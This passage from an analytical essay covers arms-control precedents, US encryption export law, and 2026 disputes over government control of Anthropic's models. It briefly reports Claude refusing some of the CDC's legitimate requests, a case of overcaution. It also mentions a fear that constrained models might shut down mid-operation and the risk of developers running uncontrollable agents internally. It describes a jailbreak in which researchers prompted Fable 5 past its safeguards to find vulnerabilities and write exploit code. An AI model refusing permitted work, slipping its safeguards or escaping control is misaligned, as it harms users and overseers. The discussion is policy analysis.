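The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, also has a purpose test. It bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. But Klyman and Piliero note that no global agency inspects members or enforces the ban. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

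The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention, then broke it with a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. A nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat ran much of the programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed tainted meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned the programme's true size only when its scientists began to defect in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

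In the 1990s, member states negotiated an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss violations and expose commercial and military secrets. Both worries were reasonable. A small laboratory can grow a dangerous pathogen, and vaccine factories use much of the same equipment.

Inspections are only part of the reason that controls on chemical weapons worked better than those on biological weapons. Large stocks of munitions are easier to find than cultures of pathogens, and the chemical convention took effect after the Cold War had ended. But the Soviet case shows that a well-worded ban will not stop a determined government if nobody can check what it is doing.

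### Why arms control succeeds or fails

Lamberth and Scharre explain the mixed record with two conditions. First, states must want restraint, which depends on how they weigh a weapon's military value against its "horribleness" (its cruelty, danger to civilians or tendency to destabilise politics). Second, restraint must be feasible, which depends on whether states can draw a clear line, keep to it and check on each other, and on how many of them need to take part.

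Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical weapons, yet states have given up only chemical weapons, because nuclear weapons are so useful to the states that have them. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control works best on weapons that are not especially valuable. They also think reciprocity matters more than a treaty's legal status. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

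By this account, states are unlikely to accept general restraints on AI, because their armies expect so much from it. They may be more willing to restrict AI that could escape their control, since a state gains no advantage from a system that acts against it. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty, partly because they were unpredictable and of doubtful military use. Rival governments might likewise agree to avoid uncontrollable AI, but only if they believed in the danger and could recognise such a system before building it. They also share an interest in keeping pathogen designs from terrorists.

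So far AI has caused nothing as visibly horrible as Ypres or Hiroshima. Klyman and Piliero observe that nuclear controls came after the bomb had destroyed two cities, and hope that governments will not need a similar catastrophe before they regulate AI. States did act early when they banned blinding lasers and nuclear weapons in space. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that a ban is easier before armies come to rely on a weapon. Some armies already use AI to suggest targets, so the easiest time to ban that use has probably passed.

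In wartime, states have generally kept to complete bans better than to rules with exceptions. A complete ban on military AI would be hard even to define, because it isn't obvious which software counts as AI. A narrower rule, such as keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, would be much clearer, but rivals could not tell whether a government was obeying it.

Even a government that means to comply may fail. In August 1940 German bombers hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and both countries abandoned the restraint they had shown in bombing cities. With AI, a state might break an agreement without knowing it, because dangerous abilities can develop from general ones, as Claude Mythos Preview's skill at hacking did. A limit on dangerous abilities would therefore need tests during development.

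Checking whether other states comply is perhaps the greatest difficulty. A government could show inspectors a permitted system and update its software after they left, which is far quicker than building a missile. Lamberth and Scharre suggest continuous monitoring, limits built into the hardware, or bans based on features that outsiders can see. For instance, states worried about swarms of small autonomous drones could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they run. Inspections can also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit, so states may refuse them even when they want the agreement.

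The number of countries that would need to agree is more encouraging, at least for training frontier models. During the Cold War, an agreement between two superpowers was often enough, and Klyman and Piliero estimated in 2024 that the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. Many more countries would need to agree once copies of a model had spread.

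Lamberth and Scharre conclude that agreements on particular military uses of AI might succeed. Such agreements would cover armies, not companies that sell models to the public.

### Which lessons apply to AI?

Nuclear controls work largely because nobody can make a bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can track. Inspectors could also count advanced AI chips, so this kind of inspection could work for AI.

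Bookkeeping can reveal a theft of 8 kg of plutonium because the plant's stock is 8 kg short, but it would not work for model weights, because copying a model leaves the original in place. There would also be less time to react. A state with stolen nuclear material still has days or months of work to do, whereas someone with stolen weights and the right computers could be running the model the same day. Inspectors might monitor a model's training, but security would have to prevent its theft, because discovering the theft would not get the model back.

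The general purpose criterion is the most promising precedent for a dual-use technology. It lets governments forbid a harmful purpose without listing every dangerous product or shutting down an industry. But its test of quantity would not work for AI models, because one copy is enough for any purpose. Inspectors would need other signs of bad intent, such as whether someone had removed a model's safeguards or trained it further on data about pathogens. The chemical convention also sends inspectors into factories, which weakens it as a precedent for regulating only the uses of AI.

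Inspections cost money, and the IAEA's dispute over plutonium shows how a small budget can keep a technical threshold looser than safety would suggest. An agency that tested AI models would also be tempted to set its threshold so that it covered only as many models as the agency could afford to examine.

Private companies lead AI development, which makes AI harder to control by treaty, though not impossible. Treaties bind states, which must then bind their companies through national law. The chemical convention works this way, and the main American chemical industry association supported it. Klyman and Piliero also point to the Outer Space Treaty, which makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space. But chemical companies gave up very little by accepting a ban on nerve gas, because they made their money from other products. A limit on the most capable models would restrict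 the main product of the leading AI companies, so they have much more reason to resist it.

Arms control has also survived failures. Four more states have the bomb despite the nuclear treaty, and Syria cheated on the chemical convention, but both agreements are still useful. Rules against the worst AI disasters may have less room for error, because a single violator could release a model that nobody can recall or lose control of one that nobody can stop.

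## What happened when governments treated software as a weapon?

The United States has used export law to keep powerful software from foreigners in two well-known cases. It restricted strong encryption until 2000, classifying it as a munition for most of that time, and gave up after the software had spread abroad. In June 2026 it restricted two of Anthropic's AI models, and the company switched them off worldwide the same evening.

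### Encryption on the munitions list

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the twentieth century its main users were soldiers, spies and diplomats, and the United States put it on the Munitions List. Americans could use any encryption at home, but they needed a State Department licence to export strong encryption programs. The National Security Agency (NSA) advised on those licences, and it had an interest in weak encryption abroad because it intercepts foreign communications.

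In practice, companies could easily export only programs with short keys, usually of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, which is few enough for a computer to try them all. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key would take 2⁸⁸ times as long. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using about 250 computers. By then banks and online shops needed encryption as much as armies did, and Netscape was offering one version of its web browser with strong encryption for Americans and another with weak encryption for everyone else.

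In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email. Somebody posted it on the internet, and people abroad soon had copies. In 1993 the US Customs Service began a criminal investigation into whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. Meanwhile MIT Press had published a book of PGP's source code, the human-readable text of the program, and the government did not stop people from taking it abroad. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

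Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy* describes a second dispute from the same years, over the Clipper chip. The NSA designed the chip to encrypt phone calls but let government agencies keep copies of the keys. Few people wanted to buy a phone whose calls officials could decrypt, and the government dropped the plan.

### Bernstein's lawsuit

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a student at Berkeley in 1990 and wanted to post it on the internet. Officials told him he needed an arms export licence, and he sued in 1995. The trial judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, ruled in 1996 that source code was speech and that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, meaning they made people get official permission before speaking. American courts very rarely allow prior restraints.

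At the end of 1996 President Clinton moved non-military encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department, which controls dual-use exports. Civilian encryption was no longer legally a weapon, but exporters of strong products still needed licences. So did Bernstein, who added the Commerce Department to his lawsuit. Patel ruled against the new rules as well in August 1997, and a federal appeals court agreed with her in May 1999, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

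Judge Fletcher, writing for the appeals court, found that the rules made scientists obtain a licence before publishing, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedural safeguards. A lawful licensing system could restrain speech only for a short, fixed period and had to allow a quick appeal in which the government must prove its case, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*. Fletcher counted source code as speech because cryptographers read it and use it to explain ideas, much as mathematicians use equations.

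The opinion never became a binding precedent. In September 1999 the court voted to have a larger group of judges rehear the case, and an order by its chief judge in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (Hug, 1999) withdrew the opinion. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing could take place. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but did not decide whether the export rules were unlawful.

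### Why the government gave way

In 1996 the government mostly changed which department issued export licences. It let companies export products with 56-bit keys only if they promised to develop products whose keys officials could recover. The government made a larger concession in January 2000, when the Commerce Department allowed companies to sell encryption of any strength to most foreign customers after a single review. Programmers who published source code online now only had to notify the government. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, writes that the 1996 changes effectively ended the "Crypto Wars", as people now call the dispute, but that date seems too early.

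The controls failed mainly because foreigners could get strong encryption without American permission, by downloading PGP or buying products made elsewhere. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The limits cost American companies sales without keeping the technology from a determined foreign government. Faster computers also made each compromise on key length obsolete. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. Bernstein's victories added the risk that the courts would strike down the rules.

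For years the controls kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products, which probably made foreign messages easier to intercept. They also created a weakness that remained after they ended. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using the old export-grade keys, and Americans were among those exposed.

Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, observes that controls on software and data have worked far less well than controls on physical goods. Encryption, for example, spread despite controls, but the world could live with that because encryption mostly protects people. The spread of a model that could design a pathogen might be much more harmful.

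### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. A person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

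Researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of it. On Friday, June 12, officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 5:21 that afternoon, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States unless they were permanent residents, so it applied to some of Anthropic's employees.

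The letter "did not provide specific details" of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

The government did this with an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The requirement takes effect at once, while a new regulation normally has to wait for public comment. The department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) writes that this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

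### Two accounts of the flaw

David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's side on X the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his account. Sacks said a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had got past the barrier between the consumer model and the full cyber abilities of Mythos. He said officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the administration issued the order "reluctantly" after Amodei declined. Sacks argued that a flaw that let people operate a cyberweapon was serious by any definition, and he accused Anthropic of putting its product ahead of safety.

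Anthropic described a much smaller problem. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The company sets its filters to block many harmless requests so that dangerous ones are less likely to get through. It said the technique had only got into this safety margin. Several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that Anthropic tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration.

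Anthropic also disputed that it had refused. A source close to the company said that officials gave no details in their first call and asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A White House official instead described "begging them for hours to work with us", according to a Politico report quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

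The evidence favours Anthropic's account of how serious the flaw was. The company named the other models that could do the same things, so outsiders could check its claim. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from firms such as Nvidia and Adobe, signed a letter supporting its position. But officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the model's full cyber abilities. If that is right, the flaw was much worse than Anthropic said.

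People may disagree about the refusal because they treat two requests, to withdraw Fable 5 and to repair it, as one. In its statement that day, Anthropic objected to recalling a model over a narrow flaw, which fits Sacks's claim that it would not withdraw Fable 5. But Anthropic could have refused to withdraw the model and still been willing to repair it.

Officials also gave more than one reason for the order. In the letter, they warned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. An official said Fable 5 should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Semafor, cited by Tom's Hardware, reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had already used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House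 had not raised this in their talks about the flaw.

These worries could all be genuine, but they call for different remedies. A better filter would fix the flaw Amazon found, but it would not repair the government's computers or find a Chinese group among Mythos's users. The letter did not explain the danger, so Anthropic could not tell from it how to get the order lifted.

### How the controls ended

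On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The list had more than 100 members, all American companies or federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could use the model too. Fable 5 stayed blocked. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

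The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In his final letter, Lutnick said Anthropic had committed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and report malicious activity. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, sets out these terms.

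Anthropic said it had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, though the filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It also said that CAISI, the US body that tests frontier models, had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The company promised officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing.

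These promises went well beyond repairing one flaw. The letter also allowed the department to restore the controls if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that the letter set no criteria for restoring them and offered the company no hearing or appeal. They add that a company under this kind of threat has little choice but to join the voluntary scheme in the executive order of June 2.

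Other developers could also see the threat. On the day Mythos 5 became partly available again, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. The government had requested this limit without issuing an export order. A more formal system for approving releases followed.

### Is using a model an export?

Bloomberg published the government's confidential first letter on June 16. The letter showed that the Commerce Department had relied on two awkward legal grounds for its action: a section of its export regulations about military intelligence, and a law that lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies.

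The biggest doubt is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Users send Fable 5 questions and receive answers, while the weights stay on servers that users cannot reach. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export if they handed over no technology or source code, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that members thought existing law did not cover it.

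The government could reply that access to a model might let foreign laboratories take some of its technology by putting a huge number of questions to it and training their own model on the answers, a process known as distillation. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the argument weak. Under export law, giving a foreigner in the United States a program in the form that computers run does not count as an export, even though a skilled person can laboriously work back from that form to the source code. It would be odd to treat the mere possibility of distillation more strictly.

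Rozenshtein suggests another theory, in which the controlled export is the model's answer. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use certain products, including software for cyberattacks, and a model's answer might contain such information. But the letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers. A rule about dangerous answers would also be hard to apply to a foreign customer who wanted help with a spreadsheet.

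The order was also far broader than the regulation it cited. That regulation concerns military intelligence services in particular countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela, but the department applied it to every foreigner in the world. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the order's factual basis. They also asked whether the department had followed the public notice process in the law on emerging technologies, and whether it had tested comparable models by the same standard.

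A court might have answered some of these questions. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order, but the government lifted the controls a week later, while the case was pending. In Bernstein's case, too, the government relaxed its rules before the appeals court could make a final ruling. An agency can keep using a legally doubtful power for a long time if it can withdraw an order whenever it might lose in court.

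### Are model weights speech?

If the First Amendment protects model weights, the government will find it much harder to make developers get permission before releasing them. Bernstein's case helps developers less than it might seem to, because Fletcher's reasoning depended on people reading source code, and nobody can read billions of weights and learn the developer's ideas. Rozenshtein made this argument two years before the Fable dispute in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), which treats weights as mainly instructions for a machine.

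A rival view, also published by Lawfare, is that there is a strong case for counting language models themselves as speech, because they are models of human expression. On this view, courts should apply their strictest test to laws that restrict the models. Courts could still uphold such laws, but only if the government showed that they were narrow and served a very important purpose.

The answer may also depend on what the government restricts. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) says that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights but probably does protect the text a model produces. It considers a limit on releasing an open-weight model, or on access to a closed one, to be a prior restraint. By that reasoning, the order of June 12 could raise a free-speech problem even if the First Amendment did not protect the weights themselves.

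Courts have not settled the question, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, still recommends that any licensing system for weights include First Amendment protections. This is sensible advice even for people who care only about safety. The June order had two of the faults that Fletcher found in the encryption rules, unlimited official discretion and poor procedure. Published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a quick appeal would make a licensing law more likely to survive in court and harder to use against a company that officials disliked. But the government would sometimes have to prove a danger to a judge within days, perhaps with secret evidence.

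### Export controls as a lever

In October 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that export controls were an appropriate way to deal with AI companies that would not cooperate. He cited past limits on encryption as a precedent and said that Anthropic had come under controls within two hours of refusing to withdraw its model (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

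Encryption is a strange precedent, given how the attempt to control it ended. But the order against Anthropic was easier to enforce than the encryption rules, because PGP was on thousands of computers that the government could not find, whereas Anthropic could cut off access to Fable 5 centrally. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that in such a case access to a capability crosses borders, not possession of the technology. The state can therefore stop a closed model within hours if its developer obeys, but not an open-weight one.

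The speed would be valuable in a real emergency, but export law is poorly targeted because it restricts foreigners, and an American criminal is just as able to misuse a model. The shutdown was worldwide only because Anthropic couldn't check nationality. Otherwise, it could have obeyed the order and kept selling Fable 5 to Americans. The order also didn't stop Anthropic's American staff from running the models inside the company, so it would have been little help against a loss of control there.

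According to Rozenshtein, the government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. If Anthropic's tests were right, attackers could have got the abilities described in the Amazon report from GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7 throughout the 18 days. Meanwhile, defenders who relied on Mythos 5 lost it for two weeks. Singling out Anthropic also made people suspect a motive other than safety, because the company was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. Sacks denied any connection.

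The order may have discouraged companies from being candid. Anthropic had warned the public for months about what Mythos could do. The security researcher Peter Girnus, quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), wrote that "if you describe your product as a munition", a government will eventually believe you. A developer that expects its warnings to be used as grounds for shutting it down has a reason to publish fewer of them. Regulators depend on those warnings because developers are usually the first to learn what a new model can do.

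## Who should control AI if it is as powerful as a weapon?

The export order of June 2026 followed a long dispute in which the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic drop its limits on military uses of Claude. The company refused, and the government declared it a security risk. Some writers concluded that no state can let a private company own or restrict a technology that could decide wars. Others thought the dispute showed how officials would abuse any power to regulate AI.

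### The contract and the ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms let them use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The terms did not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a human decision.

Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits in its terms, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger at first. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

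That autumn the department wanted to put Claude on a new platform, and told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to fight without human control, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote the existing laws. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

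On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said he would declare the company a supply chain risk if it did not accept the clause by 5 p.m. on February 27. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats conflicted because they treated Claude as both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

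Amodei refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Amodei on the Pentagon's behalf, sent him new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

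### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. The first, which Congress passed in 2010, concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged the first designation in San Francisco and the second in Washington.

In San Francisco the government's only explanation was a four-page memo by Michael. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But the company has no access to a model once the military has installed it, and the government eventually backed away from the claim. Michael also wrote that Anthropic had demanded an "approval role" in operations. He later explained that he was referring to a meeting where Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them for permission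 to make an exception to one of the limits. The remaining complaint was that the government could no longer trust Anthropic, partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, had denied it a fair chance to respond, and had misused the 2010 law. She noted that agencies had gone on to work with Anthropic on Mythos, which would be odd if they really feared sabotage. MeriTalk reported that her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The government was expected to appeal (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). Officials disagreed about what to do with the company. A week after the ruling, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms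 Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

The Washington court was more sympathetic to the government. In April it refused to suspend the designation while considering the case. It weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

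On September 25 the court upheld the designation 2-1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted a month earlier.

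Katsas's worry had some basis. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix this. But the government conceded in the San Francisco case that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands, so unpredictability does not explain why the Pentagon blacklisted only Anthropic. Unpredictability is a reason for the military to test every model carefully, and it was also Anthropic's reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons.

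On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December 2026, the two rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own supply chain under the 2018 law, but they do not let it bar its contractors from all business with Anthropic.

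### The monopoly on force

Ben Thompson argues that the government should have control because voters choose the president, who commands the military, while nobody elected Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a passage quoted by Noahpinion, Thompson writes that if AI becomes as important as nuclear weapons, Anthropic is building a power base that could rival the armed forces. He says the government must then make the company subordinate, destroy it or remove Amodei.

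Noah Smith reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that a government can no longer make laws or protect its citizens if a private force can defeat its army. He expects that a company with sole control of superintelligence would rule the world in practice, and that several companies with superintelligence would be like warlords. He therefore thinks any state will try to seize control of frontier AI in some way once the technology seems likely to become a weapon of mass destruction. He also recommends that the companies submit to state control.

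*AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, an essay published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), makes the same point with a thought experiment. In 1945, a private company tells President Truman that it has built two atomic bombs. It will sell them only with a switch that disarms them near any population centre, while it keeps an unrestricted arsenal for itself. The essay accepts that governments are not always the best stewards of an invention, but asks critics of the Pentagon to explain why someone else deserves the power more.

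All three arguments depend on AI becoming militarily decisive, and Thompson grants that it is not yet. The a16z essay argues that "If Dario is right", he has such a weapon "right now". But Amodei's comparison with a superweapon is mainly about future systems.

The argument therefore does little to justify what the government did in February and March. Truman had no other source of atomic bombs, but Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Anthropic also had no switch to disable Claude.

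Smith and Thompson could still be right about the future, and a government would be foolish to wait to act until a company could defeat its army. But a state can keep a monopoly on force without owning everything that makes force possible. In the United States, private companies build fighter jets and missiles, and the government controls who may buy them.

AI would need stricter control than jets in one respect. A jet manufacturer would need pilots and bases to use its jets against the government, but an AI developer could use agents running in its own data centres. A government worried about a private rival would therefore need to know how developers use their most capable models internally, including any they never sell.

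### Refusing a contract or destroying a company

Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, accepts part of the Pentagon's case. In an essay that Smith quotes, Ball writes that a private company probably should not set policy for the military through a contract, and that the military probably should not agree to such terms. But two administrations had agreed to them. Ball argues that the rational response was to cancel the contract and explain why. Instead, the government used a power meant for companies, such as China's Huawei, that foreign adversaries control. Ball thinks the government thereby told every investor that it would ruin a business that refused its terms, which amounts to saying that private property does not exist.

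Dwarkesh Patel agrees about the contract. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he imagined Elon Musk offering a Democratic administration the Starlink satellite network on condition that he could withdraw it from any war Congress had not authorised. Patel thinks no military could let a supplier switch off something its operations depend on, even under a condition that sounds reasonable. He said he would probably have turned Anthropic down too if he were defence secretary. Ball and Patel nevertheless joined a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case.

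Lin proposed the same rule, which is a good one while the government can buy from someone else. It lets the state control its own operations while the company continues to serve other customers. The rule would be less useful if only one company could supply what the military needed, because the country would be weaker than its enemies if that company refused the contract.

It could also become harder for the government to exclude an AI supplier. Patel expects AI to become part of how every product is built and maintained. If Claude writes the code for the Amazon cloud services that the Pentagon uses, it isn't clear how Amazon could keep Claude out of its military work. Patel suspects that most technology companies would rather lose the Pentagon's business than their AI supplier. He is warning the government not to bully companies, but his point also supports Thompson's argument, since a company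 the whole economy depended on would have real power over the state.

### Should the state take over?

Smith quotes Alex Karp, who runs the military software company Palantir, warning that the government will nationalise the technology if Silicon Valley takes people's office jobs and also refuses to help the military. This is more a political forecast than a plan. Neither Karp nor Smith explains how a takeover would work, and Smith's phrase "in some way" could mean anything from a government seat on a company's board to confiscation. The Pentagon could have used the Defense Production Act to get much of what it wanted from Anthropic without a change of owner.

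Putting AI under a single public owner could end the race that makes each company reluctant to slow down for safety. A public owner might also guard model weights better than a company does, and no chief executive could become the ruler Smith fears.

But the monopoly on force that protects the state from private rivals does not protect citizens from the state. Governments have always needed soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse terrible orders, as the border guards in Berlin did. Patel expects AI to do nearly all of soldiers' and officials' work within 20 years. A government that owned the developer could train those systems to obey every order, and no outside company could object. Patel thinks that nobody is qualified to oversee the development of superintelligence, and that replacing a company with the Pentagon would therefore not be an improvement.

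A state-owned developer would also have to regulate itself. The US Atomic Energy Commission was in a similar position because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, largely because critics thought it could not do both jobs properly.

Patel makes an exception for a single company with an insurmountable lead, but he does not settle who should own its AI system instead. His doubts about the Pentagon and the White House would apply even more strongly to a government that had the only such system. Any public owner would need some outside check, such as a legislature that could cut off its funds and inspectors who did not answer to the president.

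### Would officials abuse an AI law?

Patel objects that regulation would hand a power-hungry leader "a fully loaded bazooka" because its central terms are too vague. He says "catastrophic risk", "threats to national security" and "autonomy risk" can mean whatever a government wants. Officials could call a model manipulative for telling users that the president's tariffs were misguided, or a threat to national security for refusing to help with mass surveillance. They might forbid developers to give any model a sense of right and wrong, arguing that a model able to refuse an unlawful order is an autonomy risk.

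Governments have stretched the meaning of plainer words than these. After 2001, the National Security Agency could collect records that were "relevant" to an investigation. It used this power to collect the phone records of almost the whole country, on the theory that some of them might later be useful. A secret court approved the programme, and the public learned of it only when Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013.

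Even so, Patel expects governments to regulate AI in some way, and he sees the case for common safety rules. But he does not know how to design a regulator that a would-be despot could not use. He also wrote that he had changed his mind repeatedly while working on the essay and might do so again.

The Pentagon dispute complicates his case. The government designated Anthropic under laws from 2010 and 2018, threatened to use a 1950 law against it, and in June used export controls. Congress wrote none of these laws for AI. The lack of an AI law therefore did not protect the company, and the laws officials used instead were not designed to tell a dangerous model from a safe one.

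Patel looks at the same events and asks why anyone would give this government another weapon. He has a point, because a new regulator could do more damage. The 2010 law lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems, and Lin found that Hegseth had no authority to go further. A licensing agency could keep a model off the market, and it could make new demands each time a company wanted to release one.

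The risk of abuse therefore depends largely on how Congress writes the law. A power to stop any model that officials consider a threat would make abuse easier, while a narrower power with strong protections for developers might make it harder, but only if officials could not avoid those protections by using an older law. Congress has considered closing one such route. A defence bill in July included a provision forbidding the Pentagon to designate an American company as a supply chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

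### Limits on a regulator's power

One remedy for vague terms is to list the risks a regulator may act on. This is easiest for misuse. A law could name a specific ability, such as giving an untrained person substantial help in making a pathogen. Such a law would not apply to a model that merely criticised tariffs.

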